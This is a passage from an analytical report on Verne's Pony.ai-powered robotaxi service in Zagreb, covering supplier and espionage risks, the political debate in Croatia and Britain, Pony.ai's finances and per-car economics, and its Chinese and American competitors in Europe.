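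However, Verne would first have to notice the problem, and a local operator is better placed to protect customer records than to detect sabotage. Verne did not write the driving software, and a hidden function might look like normal behaviour until someone activated it. Verne also depends on Pony.ai to correct faults, which gives it a commercial reason to accept updates quickly.

#### Code review

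European experts could inspect the software before it runs in the cars. They might find badly protected connections, undocumented remote commands or code that sends data to an unexpected address. But they could not check the learned driving behaviour by reading code line by line, and simulator tests could easily miss a hidden response to a rare situation.

Britain's experience with Huawei shows how difficult such reviews can be. A special centre began examining the company's telecoms equipment in 2010. In 2019 its oversight board reported that it could offer only limited assurance, partly because the centre could not reliably confirm that the code it inspected matched the software in use. The review did find serious engineering faults, which attackers from any country could exploit, but the board did not attribute them to interference by the Chinese state.

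Inspectors would have to repeat at least part of the work each time Pony.ai updated its software, which would be slow and expensive for a fleet of about ten cars. It would make more sense if several European cities used the same version and shared the cost.

#### Separate update keys

The companies could set the cars to accept a software update only if both Pony.ai and a European body had digitally signed it. That body could be Verne, a testing company or a public authority.

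Requiring a second signature on updates would address the supplier risk more directly than storing data in Europe, because an order from Beijing to Pony.ai would no longer be enough to change the cars. The second signatory could also test an update on one car before releasing it to the others, or withhold it during a political crisis. Ruter's delay on signals to its Chinese buses is a simpler version of the same idea.

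The arrangement would work only if there were no other way to install software on the cars. Somebody would have to check this in Pony.ai's computers and in BAIC's parts of the vehicle. A second signature would also delay urgent safety fixes, so the European body would need staff at all hours and a fast emergency procedure.

Verne would also have to understand what it was approving. If Verne signed every version because Pony.ai said it was safe, the second key would protect against an outside attacker who stole the first key, but not against Pony.ai.

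## March to August 2026: how politicians and commentators responded

The Chinese technology in the Zagreb service seems to have drawn little public comment. Croatian politicians talked mainly about the EU money Verne had received. Fuller arguments about Chinese robotaxis came from Britain, where Uber and Lyft were planning to offer Baidu's cars, and from writers who cover the industry. Most of the people making them mentioned Zagreb only briefly or not at all.

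### The Croatian argument about money

Prime Minister Andrej Plenković had backed the project from early on. When Verne unveiled its two-seater in June 2024, he called the funding "a political choice" and put it at about €180 million, Lider (2024) reported. At that time Verne still planned to use its own car with Mobileye's system, so he was not defending a Chinese supplier.

By the end of August 2026, debate centred on whether Croatia would lose money over the missed targets. Plenković objected to judging the whole recovery plan by one project, and pointed out that Croatia and Greece had secured the largest shares of EU recovery money relative to the size of their economies (*Plenković o robotaksijima* (2026)). The government was applying for a last instalment of €2.7 billion and claimed to have met 404 of the plan's 406 targets. According to *Hrvatska traži 2,7 milijardi eura, otkriven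 problem s Rimcem* (Penić, 2026), one explanation for the robotaxi delay was that Rimac had not received permits from Germany. Finance minister Ćorić praised the idea of the project but admitted that he did not know its details, IntelliNews reported.

The press was harsher. vecernji.ba's *Propao projekt robotaksija* complained that the state had in effect given a private project an interest-free loan. The European Commission's doubts also concerned the grant. *Hrvatska bi zbog Rimca mogla ostati bez europskih milijuna* (Palokaj, 2026) reported that in November the Commission was asking Croatia to explain the robotaxi targets and some unfinished primary school classrooms, and that it could reduce the instalment.

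None of these statements deals with Pony.ai, BAIC or the data the cars collect. Comments on those subjects from the city of Zagreb or Croatia's security services are hard to find. The government may still have looked into them, since security services rarely publish such work. Ministers who had spent years promoting a Croatian robotaxi also had little to gain from drawing attention to the Chinese car that replaced it.

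### A Croatian brand on Chinese technology

Tym Syrytczyk of the Institute for Driverless Transport, a new think tank, made the most direct criticism of the Zagreb arrangement in *A thousand Chinese Robotaxis could lock down London*, a guest post for the British journalist James O'Malley's newsletter. Syrytczyk argues that Verne has "scrubbed" the service of its national identity by putting its own brand on it. Passengers and many regulators may think the service is Croatian, although little of the technology is. Syrytczyk adds that nobody outside the companies knows how much control Verne has over the cars, or how much access Pony.ai keeps.

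The point about control is fair. The accusation of hiding the cars' origin goes somewhat too far, because Pony.ai's name was in the first announcement and in the press, where newmobility.news described the car and the driving system under the heading "Chinese knowhow". Still, a passenger who has only heard of Verne could easily miss the cars' Chinese origin.

Syrytczyk also suspects that Verne rushed the launch to meet a deadline for its EU grant, and doubts that it had time to examine Pony.ai's supply chain properly. The dates fit this suspicion, as Pejković took the first paid ride on 30 March, one day before the grant project was originally due to end. But Verne had already promised a service for spring 2026, and a ride in an Arcfox could not replace the new vehicle that the project was meant to produce. It is not publicly known what supply-chain checks Verne carried out.

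Syrytczyk recommends Switzerland as a better model. The public bus company PostAuto plans to run a service there with Baidu's cars from 2027. PostAuto owns the vehicles and the data they collect, and it may take the cars apart to look for hidden switches. All remote operators must work in Switzerland and hold a Swiss driving licence. In June the Swiss roads office approved the cars for an 80-square-kilometre area in the east of the country, at first with safety drivers.

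Verne owns its cars too, so ownership alone does not make the Swiss arrangement safer. The other Swiss terms would be useful in Zagreb, though outsiders do not know whether Verne's contract already includes some of them. Taking a car apart can reveal an undocumented modem, but not how the driving software would react to a rare signal. Syrytczyk implies that the Swiss terms also keep Baidu from controlling that software, but does not explain how, given that Baidu's engineers write it.

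### British worries about passengers' data

British members of parliament raised concerns about Baidu in London early in 2026, before the Zagreb agreement. Several of them spoke to the parliamentary magazine The House for its article *Who's Behind The Wheel Of Self-Driving Taxis?* (2026).

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, worries that personal information could reach the Chinese state, especially information about Hong Kongers, Tibetans, Uyghurs and Chinese dissidents living in Britain. Beijing already pursues some of them abroad, for instance by offering bounties for Hong Kong democracy campaigners. A record of a taxi ride could show where a dissident lives and whom they meet, although most passengers' records would be of little interest to a foreign government.

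This is a good argument because it holds even if China collects data on only a few trips by a few people. How far it applies to Zagreb depends on who receives the booking records. If Verne and Uber don't share passengers' names with Pony.ai, someone in China would have to identify a passenger from video or a pattern of addresses, which is harder but still possible.

Other MPs wanted to stop the London trials. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, said he would like any pilot using Chinese technology to be blocked, because such cars "data-harvest" their users. Wera Hobhouse, a Liberal Democrat whom Hong Kong refused entry in 2025, was among those who wanted no pilot until the government could prove that it posed no risk to national security or public safety. No connected car could pass that test, so applying it to every supplier would rule out Waymo as well.

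Sam Goodman of the China Strategic Risks Institute objected more narrowly to Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine and takes part in the country's internet censorship. Goodman doubted that such a company could be trusted with British passengers' data. This objection does not apply to Pony.ai in Zagreb, since Pony.ai does not run a search engine, but the company has the same legal duty to help the Chinese authorities.

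Luke Akehurst, another Labour MP, asked the transport secretary in January about the risk that a hostile state could disable electric buses through their internet connections. Sobel thinks AI-powered devices should have a kill switch controlled by the government of the country where they operate. That would let the authorities halt a fleet without waiting for the supplier. It would not by itself prevent the supplier from halting the fleet, and it would give hackers another target.

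Alessandro Arduino, a lecturer at King's College London, considered a kill switch less urgent than finding out whether the operators could protect their data from malicious outsiders. The EU's experts had instead ranked physical manipulation above data leaks. But they were judging how much harm an attack could do, while Arduino was asking what needed attention first, so the two views may be closer than they seem.

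### How many cars it would take to block a city

Syrytczyk's larger argument is that because all the cars in a fleet run much the same software, one fault, bad update or successful attack can make many of them behave the same way at once. Earlier in 2026, hundreds of Baidu's robotaxis in the Chinese city of Wuhan suddenly stopped, some of them in moving traffic, in what Syrytczyk says was described as a cybersecurity incident. Baidu has promised to store its British service data in Britain, but Syrytczyk does not find this reassuring enough because the promise does not determine who can send the cars new software.

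The Wuhan case is good evidence that a whole fleet can stop at once, but it is not evidence of foreign sabotage. Syrytczyk acknowledges that there is no sign of foul play by Chinese operators in Britain. An American fleet could fail in the same way, so the supplier's nationality matters only if someone might cause the failure on purpose.

Verne's fleet in Zagreb is much too small to pose the threat in Syrytczyk's title. In May it had about ten cars for 90 square kilometres. Zagreb has roughly 770,000 inhabitants, so if only one in a hundred were driving at a given moment, there would be 7,700 cars on the road, and Verne's would make up about 0.13% of them. On the same rough assumption, London, with about nine million people, would have 90,000 moving cars. Waymo's hundred cars there would be about 0.1% of the traffic, and a thousand robotaxis would be about 1%.

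How much a stopped car disrupts traffic depends on where it stands. Four cars side by side can close a four-lane street, so ten could close two such streets and a thousand could close 250, if someone put them in the right places. A command to stop immediately would leave the cars scattered, and many would block only one lane or none. An attacker who controlled the driving software might cause more disruption by having each car stop only when it reached a busy junction, bridge or tunnel.

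How fast people can clear the road also matters. Until September, every Zagreb robotaxi had an operator behind the wheel, who could drive it away as long as the controls still responded. Without operators, the city would need tow trucks. It could probably remove ten cars within hours, but a thousand would take much longer, partly because the trucks would be stuck in the same traffic. Sending the stopped cars another command might not work if the attacker had also cut off their connection.

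A thousand robotaxis could therefore cause serious disruption for a day, though "lock down" is probably too strong for a city the size of London. In Zagreb, a thousand cars in the current service area would be eleven per square kilometre, and the danger would be greater. Syrytczyk expects that Baidu's London fleet could grow beyond a hundred cars in less than a year, and wants governments to settle the rules before people depend on the service.

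#### Robotaxis and private Chinese cars

Europeans already own far more Chinese cars than Verne will operate for years to come. Verne's robotaxis differ from those cars in several ways, which may explain why even a handful of them would cause concern.

| | Robotaxi in Zagreb | Privately owned Chinese car |
|---|---|---|
| Who drives | Software, which already controls the steering and brakes | Usually a person, who can resist or correct a fault |
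| Who chooses the destination | The passenger, and between rides the operator | The owner |
| Time on the road | Most of the day, in busy areas | A small part of the day |
| Software | One system for the whole fleet | Many brands, models and versions |
| Where it goes | Only a set zone | Anywhere, including garages at homes and workplaces |

An attacker could block streets more easily with a robotaxi than with a private car, because there is no driver to overcome and no need to find a way from the car's modem to its brakes. A company that controls dispatching could also gather empty robotaxis in one place. But there are more private cars, and a malicious update to a popular model could stop thousands of them across a country.

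The comparison between robotaxis and private cars is less clear for spying. A robotaxi has more and better sensors, drives all day, and films people who never chose to use it. Syrytczyk points out that a company could send robotaxis past an important building repeatedly to see who goes in and out. But a private car can accompany an officer or a civil servant to work, park there for eight hours and take them home, which ten robotaxis in the centre of Zagreb cannot do.

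Syrytczyk considers a related objection, that Britain is already full of Chinese-made technology, including iPhones with cameras, and replies that Apple controls the software and data on those phones even though they are assembled in China. By that standard, an Arcfox with European driving software would cause less concern than a Volkswagen with Pony.ai's. The place of manufacture would still matter, because BAIC's own connection to the car would need checking.

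### Dependence on Chinese suppliers

People can object to depending on Pony.ai even if they trust the company. Highways News' *Europe set to becomes the new battleground for Chinese autonomous vehicles*, which summarises a Modern Diplomacy article written before the Zagreb deal, lists competition, data security and dependence on Chinese technology as risks for Europe. It also describes expected benefits from investment and cooperation with European carmakers. Bolt's founder similarly welcomed Chinese partners but warned against ending up without European technology.

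The argument is roughly that Chinese companies offer a system that works now at a price operators can afford, so European developers lose customers, and with them the driving experience and income they need to improve. After some years, operators would have few other systems to choose from, and the supplier could raise its prices. Beijing could also restrict exports or updates during a trade dispute, without anyone tampering with the cars.

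Verne shows how dependence on a Chinese supplier could begin. BAIC builds Pony.ai's equipment into the Arcfox at the factory, so Verne could not simply install another company's software if Pony.ai stopped supporting its own. Europe still had alternatives, though. Waymo was testing in London, and the British company Wayve was preparing supervised rides there with Uber. Choosing Waymo would replace dependence on China with dependence on the United States, which some Europeans would accept more easily than others.

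Rules on data and software updates would not solve this problem. Europe would need its own driving systems, and customers willing to buy them while they were still worse or more expensive. Croatia's grant did little to help, because Verne had always intended to get its driving software from outside suppliers. Ursula von der Leyen has called for a Europe-wide strategy to keep pace with China and the United States in self-driving cars. Highways News also reports concern that protectionism could slow progress and provoke a trade conflict.

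#### A warning that Europe might close

In mid-June 2026 *China's Autonomous European Beachhead Might Have an Expiration Date*, from the industry newsletter The Road to Autonomy, predicted that the Chinese companies' good fortune in Europe might not last. It counted Chinese robotaxis in five EU countries, and permits that would bring the total to seven, about a quarter of the member states. In two weeks alone, Baidu had received its Swiss permit, WeRide had announced a Madrid service with Uber, and Pony.ai had announced its Luxembourg pilot.

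The newsletter compares this with Huawei. European countries let the company supply their mobile networks, the EU issued voluntary guidelines in 2020, and by 2026 it was working on a law that would force operators to remove the equipment. The newsletter says the same "might" happen to robotaxis once Europe has benefited from cheap technology and learned from local partnerships.

The comparison shows that the EU can turn advice into an obligation when member states ignore the advice, but it is a weaker guide to timing. A ban would be easier to carry out while there are only a few dozen cars to remove, but governments may see no hurry when there are so few.

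### Riders, governments and the companies

*Zagreb Passengers Shower Praise on Verne Robotaxi Service* (Simmonds, 2026) reports that, by Verne's account, about 90% of the first passengers gave the service four or five stars out of five. These passengers had chosen to try a robotaxi at a promotional fare, so their ratings suggest that the rides were pleasant but cannot establish that the cars are safe.

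The case for lower prices is so far based on promises. In 2024 Mate Rimac said that Verne would offer an experience like that of billionaires with their own drivers "for the price of a regular ride". The operator's wages are a major obstacle, so keeping that promise depends on removing the operator from the car.

Governments that welcomed robotaxis tended to talk about innovation and safety. Heidi Alexander, the British transport secretary, called the plans of Uber and Lyft to bring Baidu's cars to London a "vote of confidence" in her government's policy. London's transport authority was interested in whether the technology could make roads safer, but worried about writing rules fast enough. In June 2026, eighteen EU countries agreed to set up large cross-border test areas for autonomous vehicles and to coordinate their permits, a step that would help both European and Chinese developers.

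Chinese official media presented the expansion as a partnership. People's Daily Online's *Chinese autonomous taxi technology enters European markets* (2026), an article from the state-run China Daily, describes the Zagreb service as operated by Verne with Pony.ai's technology and mentions the operators on board. It also covers WeRide's plan for a public service in Denmark in the first half of 2027. The difficulties it discusses are technical and regulatory. In it, Ron Zheng of the consultancy Roland Berger explains that Chinese companies have to adapt their software with local data because European signs, rules and traffic are so different.

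The article does not mention spying or sabotage, so it does not answer the critics. Its emphasis on local data even touches on what worries them, since that data has to be collected on European streets. Still, the article fairly describes how the companies enter the market, and People's Daily Online is right that local partners and regulators will largely decide how far they get.

The companies have answered in general terms. Uber told The House that it works only with partners, from any country, that meet its standards and comply with all laws on safety, security and privacy. The EU's experts had found that those laws do too little about the risk of a government putting pressure on a supplier from its country, so complying with them does not remove that risk. Baidu did not respond to the magazine, but it has previously denied links to the Chinese state and military. The British government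 promised rigorous safety and cybersecurity assessments of every proposed service.

### The evidence on spying by cars

Nobody has publicly shown that China systematically spies through cars. *Chinesische Autos*, a November 2026 report in the Austrian trade magazine Industriemagazin, reached the same conclusion. European security agencies had by then taken an interest in the cars' cameras, microphones and location data.

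This is only weak evidence that no spying takes place, because outsiders can rarely check what a car transmits or who opens a recording in China, and an intelligence service would try to hide its work. But neither point is evidence of spying, because both would apply equally to a company that had done nothing wrong. Europeans therefore know that the cars could be used for spying, but not how likely it is.

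A Norwegian case from September 2026 shows how easily people can mistake one for the other. Soldiers of the Home Guard, a reserve force, used rental cars in and around Oslo during the force's largest exercise of the year. While waiting, some soldiers tapped on a car's screen and found stored videos. *Kinesiskeide leiebiler filmet forsvarsøvelse* (Balgaard and Rønning, 2026) reports that the recordings showed who got in and out, where the cars went, how long they stayed and even the codes that soldiers typed to open gates. The soldiers kept using the cars because they had few others.

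Deccan Chronicle's *Chinese Cars Squeal On Norway's Military; Norway Yet To Confirm* (2026), using an AFP story, reported that at least two of the cars were Deepals, a Chinese brand. The Home Guard could not rule out that the recordings had reached someone in China. However, there is no evidence that they ever left the cars, as *Soldiers’ gate codes were captured by dashcams they forgot to switch off* (Udinmwen, 2026) pointed out, and dashcams from any country could have stored the same pictures.

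The rental company belongs to the Chinese group Geely through Volvo Cars. Volvo Cars denied that this ownership created a security risk and said it could not share data with Geely without a legal basis. Its answer does not cover Deepal, which belongs to a different Chinese group, Changan. The carmaker may have its own connection to the car.

Some armed forces have taken or planned precautions without waiting for proof. Syrytczyk writes that some British military officials have forbidden staff to connect their phones to Chinese vehicles or discuss more sensitive matters in them, although Britain has no national policy on such cars at military sites. In November 2026 the Austrian army's spokesman, Michael Bauer, announced a plan to bar certain vehicles from its premises, including employees' private cars. Bauer said that information from Chinese cars could reach Chinese intelligence, but the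 broadcaster ORF's report presented no evidence of a specific case (*Strah od špijunaže* (2026)).

Such a precaution is reasonable without proof because it only requires employees to park elsewhere. Banning a taxi service from a whole city is more disruptive and needs a better reason. In Zagreb, Verne could exclude the streets around barracks and ministries from its service area, although a long-range camera might still record the entrances from the next junction.

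## August 2026: the plan for 2,000 cars and Pony.ai's overseas business

Verne opened the Zagreb service with about ten cars. Four months later, on 14 August 2026, Pony.ai and Uber announced plans to deploy more than 2,000 Pony.ai robotaxis in Europe. According to *Pony.ai and Uber Expand Partnership to Deploy Over 2,000 Robotaxis in Europe* (2026), the cars would go to Zagreb and four other cities, and the companies also plan to deploy in the Middle East. An equal split would put about 400 cars in each of the five European cities.

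The companies did not name the four cities or give a timetable, as Nordqvist noted in *Pony.ai and Uber plan more than 2,000 robotaxis across five European cities* (2026). Some coverage made the plan sound more settled than it was. Tech.eu's *Uber ups robotaxi offensive in Europe, with partnership expansion* reported that the two companies "are deploying" the cars. It also counted four cities instead of five.

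Pony.ai, Uber and Verne had already spoken in March of "thousands" of robotaxis over the next few years, so the August figure of 2,000 was less of an increase than it seemed. The August announcement set a number for Europe and gave Verne a smaller part. Verne owns the fleet in Zagreb, but Pony.ai and Uber may pick other local companies to run the cars elsewhere.

### What is binding

Pony.ai described the deal in different terms. The announcement of 14 August mentions only "plans to collaborate". Four days later, Peng told analysts that Pony.ai had signed a commercial agreement and that the 2,000 cars were "under the current contract", according to the transcript of the *Second Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026). The company's Hong Kong filing of the same day, *Unaudited Financial Results for the Second Quarter* (2026), also refers to a "contracted deployment".

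Neither company has published the contract. It might oblige Uber to pay for a fixed number of cars by a fixed date, or it might only set the terms for cars that the partners decide to deploy later. The second is more likely, because the announcement leaves open who will fund and own the cars in each city, and it is hard to place a firm order until that is decided.

Pony.ai also cites more than 4,000 cars for all its foreign markets, including the 2,000 for Uber. Peng called these "vehicle commitments" on the August call, but the filing describes them as vehicles "under agreements in negotiation", and the company's article *Pony.ai Reports Record Growth in Paid Robotaxi Services* calls them "planned and potential". The cars were still under negotiation three months later, according to Pony.ai's third-quarter results, filed in Hong Kong as *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). The written descriptions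 are probably more careful, so the 4,000 cars are better read as a sales pipeline than as orders.

The figure is only a pipeline, but it is well above the one Pony.ai gave in April. *Pony.ai Drives Commercialization at Scale with Lower-Cost Robotaxis* says the company was then planning to deploy more than 1,000 cars of an overseas Gen-7 version.

### London and Manchester

Pony.ai and Uber have since named two cities, both in Britain. They announced London on 8 October and expected to start testing there within weeks. Gasgoo's *Pony.ai Officially Announces Expansion into London* (2026) described this as a step in the August plan. Peng had earlier called London "a huge market with great potential" but declined to give a launch date, citing "many moving parts", as Browning (2026) reported in *Uber to bring Pony AI’s robotaxis to London network alongside Wayve*.

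Manchester followed on 14 October. Pony.ai's cars were already mapping the city's streets with safety drivers at the wheel, but they carried no passengers, and the local transport authority had received no applications to run driverless taxis. Browning (2026) adds in *Uber and Pony AI take robotaxis to Manchester* that Verne is also taking part there, contributing its experience of running a fleet. In mid-November Pony.ai reported road tests in Manchester and was still preparing its London deployment.

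If both cities count towards the four, two remain unnamed. Britain is outside the EU, so neither EU vehicle approval nor any EU restriction on Chinese suppliers would apply to these cars. The companies need a permit there under a new national scheme before they can carry passengers without a safety driver.

Pony.ai's chief technology officer, Tiancheng Lou, gave analysts a good reason in August to expect a slow build-up. He said a system with one accident every thousand kilometres could easily get through a demonstration. But a hundred cars with that system, each driving 300 kilometres a day, would have about thirty accidents daily. Rare faults appear only after a lot of driving, and Lou argued that a company cannot shorten the process by putting thousands of cars on the road at once. Regulators therefore start with a small fleet and allow a larger one when the small one has proved safe.

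Lou was explaining why new competitors will find it hard to catch up, but his argument applies equally to Pony.ai in a new city. Going from ten cars to 400 in Zagreb would take several such steps, and EU approval rules also limit the number of cars.

### Who buys the cars and who is paid

Pony.ai calls its growth plan, which covers China and foreign markets, a "dual-engine" strategy. In China's largest cities, it pays for many of the robotaxis itself, collects the fares and bears any losses. Abroad, it relies on the joint deployment model, in which, as Peng put it, "our partners fund the fleet". It also uses this model for some of its cars in China.

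Under the model, Pony.ai can earn money in three ways, according to *小马智行* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅). It can sell a partner the finished car, charge a licence fee for its self-driving software, and take a fee or a share of the fares for supporting the service. The sale brings in money once, on delivery. The licence fee continues only as long as the partner keeps the car in use, and a share of the fares depends on how many people ride.

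Most of Pony.ai's money from partners so far seems to come from selling cars. Leo Wang, the chief financial officer (called Haojun Wang in earlier interviews), said in August that the company was "currently recognizing upfront vehicle delivery revenues" and expected income from shared fares to follow. This makes it more likely that Verne bought its cars from Pony.ai rather than directly from BAIC, although no one has confirmed it.

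The arrangement moves much of the risk to whoever owns the cars. If Verne bought ten cars for €60,000 each (an assumed price) and nobody used them, it would have €600,000 worth of idle robotaxis, while Pony.ai would already have been paid. But 虎嗅 argues that Pony.ai still faces the risk of weak demand. A partner that loses money will not order more cars, and Pony.ai will not receive the licence fees or its share of the fares.

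Car sales can therefore make the foreign business look healthier than it is. Pony.ai's product revenue, which includes sales of these cars, rose 124.5% in the first nine months of 2026, and its service revenue rose 66%. 虎嗅 considers this too little to prove that regular software income is driving the growth. Repeat orders would be better evidence, because a partner places them after seeing what the first cars earn.

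Partners might still find the terms attractive. Peng said Uber had chosen Pony.ai because its technology was reliable at scale and its total cost per mile was the lowest in the industry, but he did not give a figure. Uber also works with other suppliers. It already offers supervised rides in London in cars driven by Wayve's software, and it has agreements with Baidu, Momenta and WeRide, so it can press each supplier for a lower price.

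### The fleet and the losses

Pony.ai had 1,159 robotaxis at the end of 2025. It first aimed for more than 3,000 by the end of 2026 and had raised the target to 3,500 by August. The table combines its second- and third-quarter results. Revenue for January to March is the half-year total minus second-quarter revenue.

| 2026 | Robotaxis at the end | Total revenue | Revenue from robotaxis |
|---|---|---|---|
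| January–March | 1,446 | $34.3 million | $8.6 million |
| April–June | 1,975 | $36.2 million | $12.1 million |
| July–September | 2,768 | $44.6 million | $17.8 million |

The new target is within reach, since Pony.ai added 793 cars in the third quarter and needed another 732 in the fourth. But Wang referred to the summer fleet as "vehicles produced", so the count may include cars that were not yet carrying passengers.

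Robotaxi revenue includes both fares and sales of cars to partners, so it isn't a measure of fares alone. Fare revenue in the third quarter was almost five times as high as a year earlier. Pony.ai's self-driving trucks, which mostly haul freight in China, brought in slightly more than its robotaxis.

Pony.ai is still losing money. Its net loss grew from $45.4 million in the second quarter to $136.3 million in the third, mostly because the tradable securities it holds as investments gained value in the second quarter and lost value in the third. Its operating loss barely changed, rising from $65.7 million to $68.7 million.

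Investment gains are also the most likely reason for Pony.ai's profit in the fourth quarter of 2025. The company had lost $69.7 million on its operations in the previous quarter and was losing a similar amount by the following spring, so it is very unlikely that the business became profitable in between.

In the third quarter Pony.ai made a gross profit of $7.9 million and spent $60.1 million on research and development, its main expense. At the end of September it had about $1.15 billion in cash and similar holdings, enough for more than three and a half years at the rate it was then using cash. Verne therefore has little reason to fear that its supplier will soon run out of money.

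#### The foreign share

Pony.ai's quarterly results divide revenue by type of business, not by country, so the foreign share is unclear. Its rival WeRide does publish its foreign share, which was 45.7% in the third quarter, according to *Robotaxi双子星三季报* (2026) from the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (东方财富网).

Fares from Zagreb add little to Pony.ai's revenue. The service completed "thousands" of rides between 8 April and 31 October. Even 10,000 rides at the launch price of €1.99 would have brought in less than €20,000, which the partners have to share. Pony.ai's revenue in the first nine months of the year was $115 million. For now, Zagreb is worth more to the company as an advertisement. Wang called it "a powerful showcase" that had helped win other foreign contracts.

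### What one car earns in a day

Pony.ai claims its Gen-7 robotaxis broke even per car in Guangzhou in November 2025 and in Shenzhen in February 2026. According to 虎嗅, the calculation includes wear on the car and driving kit, charging, maintenance, remote assistance, insurance and ground staff. It leaves out head office, research, and the cost of starting in new cities and countries. The Guangzhou result came from the first two weeks of commercial service, when each car averaged about 23 rides a day, according to Particle.news' *Pony.ai Reports 72% Q3 Growth, Reaches Guangzhou Breakeven*.

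Pony.ai earned about €2 per ride on its best day in Shenzhen. If it earns the same per ride in Guangzhou, a car there would earn about €46 a day from 23 rides. Since the car breaks even, its direct costs would also be about €46 a day.

The car probably accounts for around a third of this. Pony.ai forecasts that its 2027 model will cost roughly €30,000 at most, or €16 a day over an assumed five years. Today's cars probably cost more, but then the other costs must be lower, because the claim to break even fixes the total.

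Lou says three people can handle the daily operation of 100 robotaxis, partly because the cars find a free charger and park by themselves. If so, staff would cost about €1 per car per day, assuming each person costs €40 a day. 虎嗅 points out that Pony.ai has not fully explained whether the three include remote assistants and engineers. The remaining €29 would cover everything else, such as electricity, repairs and insurance. After the latest renewal, insuring a Gen-7 car cost about 40% as much as insuring a taxi with a driver, down from 50% in 2025.

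For Zagreb, the calculation below keeps the 23 rides and changes the rest. All of the following are assumptions, because the companies have not published their costs there:

- the car costs €60,000 after shipping, duties and adaptation, and lasts five years;
- a safety operator costs the employer €12 an hour and works through the 14-hour day in shifts;
- support staff cost €100 per person per day, still with three for every 100 cars;
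- other costs are half as high again as in Guangzhou;
- a normal fare is €7, and a booking platform such as Uber keeps a quarter of it.

| Per car per day | Guangzhou | Zagreb, €1.99 fare, operator | Zagreb, €7 fare, operator | Zagreb, €7 fare, no operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fares from 23 rides | €46 | €46 | €161 | €161 |
| Booking platform | – | – | −€40 | −€40 |
| Car | −€16 | −€33 | −€33 | −€33 |
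| Safety operator | – | −€168 | −€168 | – |
| Support staff | −€1 | −€3 | −€3 | −€3 |
| Other costs | −€29 | −€44 | −€44 | −€44 |
| Result | €0 | −€202 | −€127 | +€41 |

The operator costs more than everything else in the car's daily budget combined. On these assumptions, the average fare would have to be more than €14 to cover the costs with an operator, but less than €5 would be enough without one. Higher European fares therefore help Pony.ai's partners only if the authorities let them remove the operator. The price of the car matters much less, because halving it would save about €16 a day.

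The number of rides is just as important, and 23 a day is far above what Zagreb has achieved. Even 10,000 rides over the 207 days to the end of October would be about 48 a day for the whole fleet, or five per car with ten cars. At five rides a day, a car without an operator would lose €54 a day even at the €7 fare. It would need about 16 rides a day to break even.

For months most people in Zagreb could not book a ride, so the low figure is not evidence that they are uninterested. The fleet covered more than 200,000 kilometres in that time, an average of at least 20 kilometres per ride, in a zone about ten kilometres across. Much of that driving must therefore have been for testing or on the way to the next customer.

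A small fleet also costs more per car to support, because the partners can't hire just the three-tenths of an employee that ten cars would need. If three people had to be on duty for those ten cars, support would cost €30 per car instead of €3, and the surplus in the last column would fall from €41 to €14. This is one reason the partners want hundreds of cars in each city.

If all 2,000 planned cars each made €41 a day, they would produce about €30 million a year for the owners, the local operators and Pony.ai to divide. Pony.ai spends about $60 million on research in a single quarter. The European plan could become a decent business for its partners, but it would not make Pony.ai profitable without a much larger fleet elsewhere or higher returns.

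#### The cost of entering a city

Pony.ai says it can now enter new cities cheaply. Lou told analysts that dozens of engineers used to study local traffic, find the system's errors, and retrain and retest it. The latest version of the PonyWorld simulator does most of this automatically, and a few people check the results.

One of Lou's examples was Zagreb, where drivers hardly ever slow down when they have right of way, even near blind corners. The simulator detected this difference from China, and Pony.ai quickly trained a version of the software to suit. The system also has to learn how often people do something. Drivers in both countries change lanes without looking behind them, but not equally often, and software that overestimates how often they do it will brake unnecessarily.

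This may well mean Pony.ai needs fewer engineers. Whether it also speeds up a launch is less clear, because a launch also depends on permits, partners and test driving. Pony.ai and Verne still had an operator on every public ride months after they opened their service in Zagreb.

### Other foreign markets

Pony.ai wanted to be in 20 cities by the end of 2026, nearly half of them outside China. Outside Europe, it has made the most progress in Singapore, where it works with ComfortDelGro, a large taxi and transport company, in the Punggol district. The service was at first only for invited passengers, but the partners opened it to the public in the second quarter of 2026 through ComfortDelGro's app, Zig. ComfortDelGro runs the fleet, as Verne does in Zagreb.

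In Luxembourg, Pony.ai, Bolt and Stellantis started the pilot they had announced in June. They are testing safety, performance and regulatory readiness, and want to be ready for fully driverless operation by the end of the programme. Luxembourg was Pony.ai's first European base, but Zagreb overtook it.

Pony.ai was supposed to begin fully driverless operation in Dubai in 2026, but it did not mention a launch in its second- or third-quarter results. Its August agreement with Uber includes a promise to deploy in the Middle East but no date. The two companies had originally planned to begin their partnership in that region, but Europe has moved ahead of it.

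The same results list no new step in South Korea, which Peng had named in 2025 as a place to expand. They include a memorandum with the ride-hailing company inDrive and Nvidia to explore robotaxis in Kazakhstan. A memorandum of this kind is easy to sign, but the next steps can take a long time, as Pony.ai's agreements with Luxembourg and Stellantis show.

### Chinese rivals in Europe

In Europe, Pony.ai competes with three other Chinese developers, and Uber works with all of them. The table includes WeRide's and Baidu's plans in Denmark and Switzerland.

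| Company | Partners | Places and stage |
|---|---|---|
| Pony.ai | Uber and Verne; Bolt and Stellantis | Paid rides in Zagreb; tests in Luxembourg and Manchester; London in preparation |
| WeRide | Uber in Madrid | Pilot in Madrid announced for 2026; public service in Denmark planned for the first half of 2027 |
| Baidu | Uber and Lyft in London; PostAuto in Switzerland | Tests in London, with public rides planned for 2027; Swiss service planned from 2027, after approval for cars with safety drivers |
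| Momenta | Uber | Trial in Munich in November 2026 |

Pony.ai was first to sell rides in the EU, but its lead is small. All four companies can offer a local partner roughly the same arrangement, and they share some partners. WeRide had more than 1,800 robotaxis at the end of July and was active in 13 countries, according to 虎嗅, which warns that the companies count their fleets differently. Baidu's robotaxis covered 30 cities by October, and the company can finance losses for a long time.

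Waymo may be the stronger competitor. It was aiming for a fully driverless passenger service in London by the end of 2026, and has reportedly set up companies in France, the Netherlands, Spain and Germany. Unlike the Chinese developers, it would not face European restrictions on Chinese software. A city or fleet operator that expects such restrictions might prefer Waymo even at a higher price, because having to withdraw cars that run Chinese software after two years would also be expensive.

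## August and September 2026: Uber bookings, rides without an operator and the limits of EU approval

On 19 August 2026, five days after Pony.ai and Uber announced their plan for 2,000 cars, Uber began offering robotaxi rides in Zagreb. On 10 September, Pony.ai and Verne started test rides with nobody in the driver's seat. The public cannot book these rides, and Verne needs further permission before it can sell them.

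### Booking through Uber

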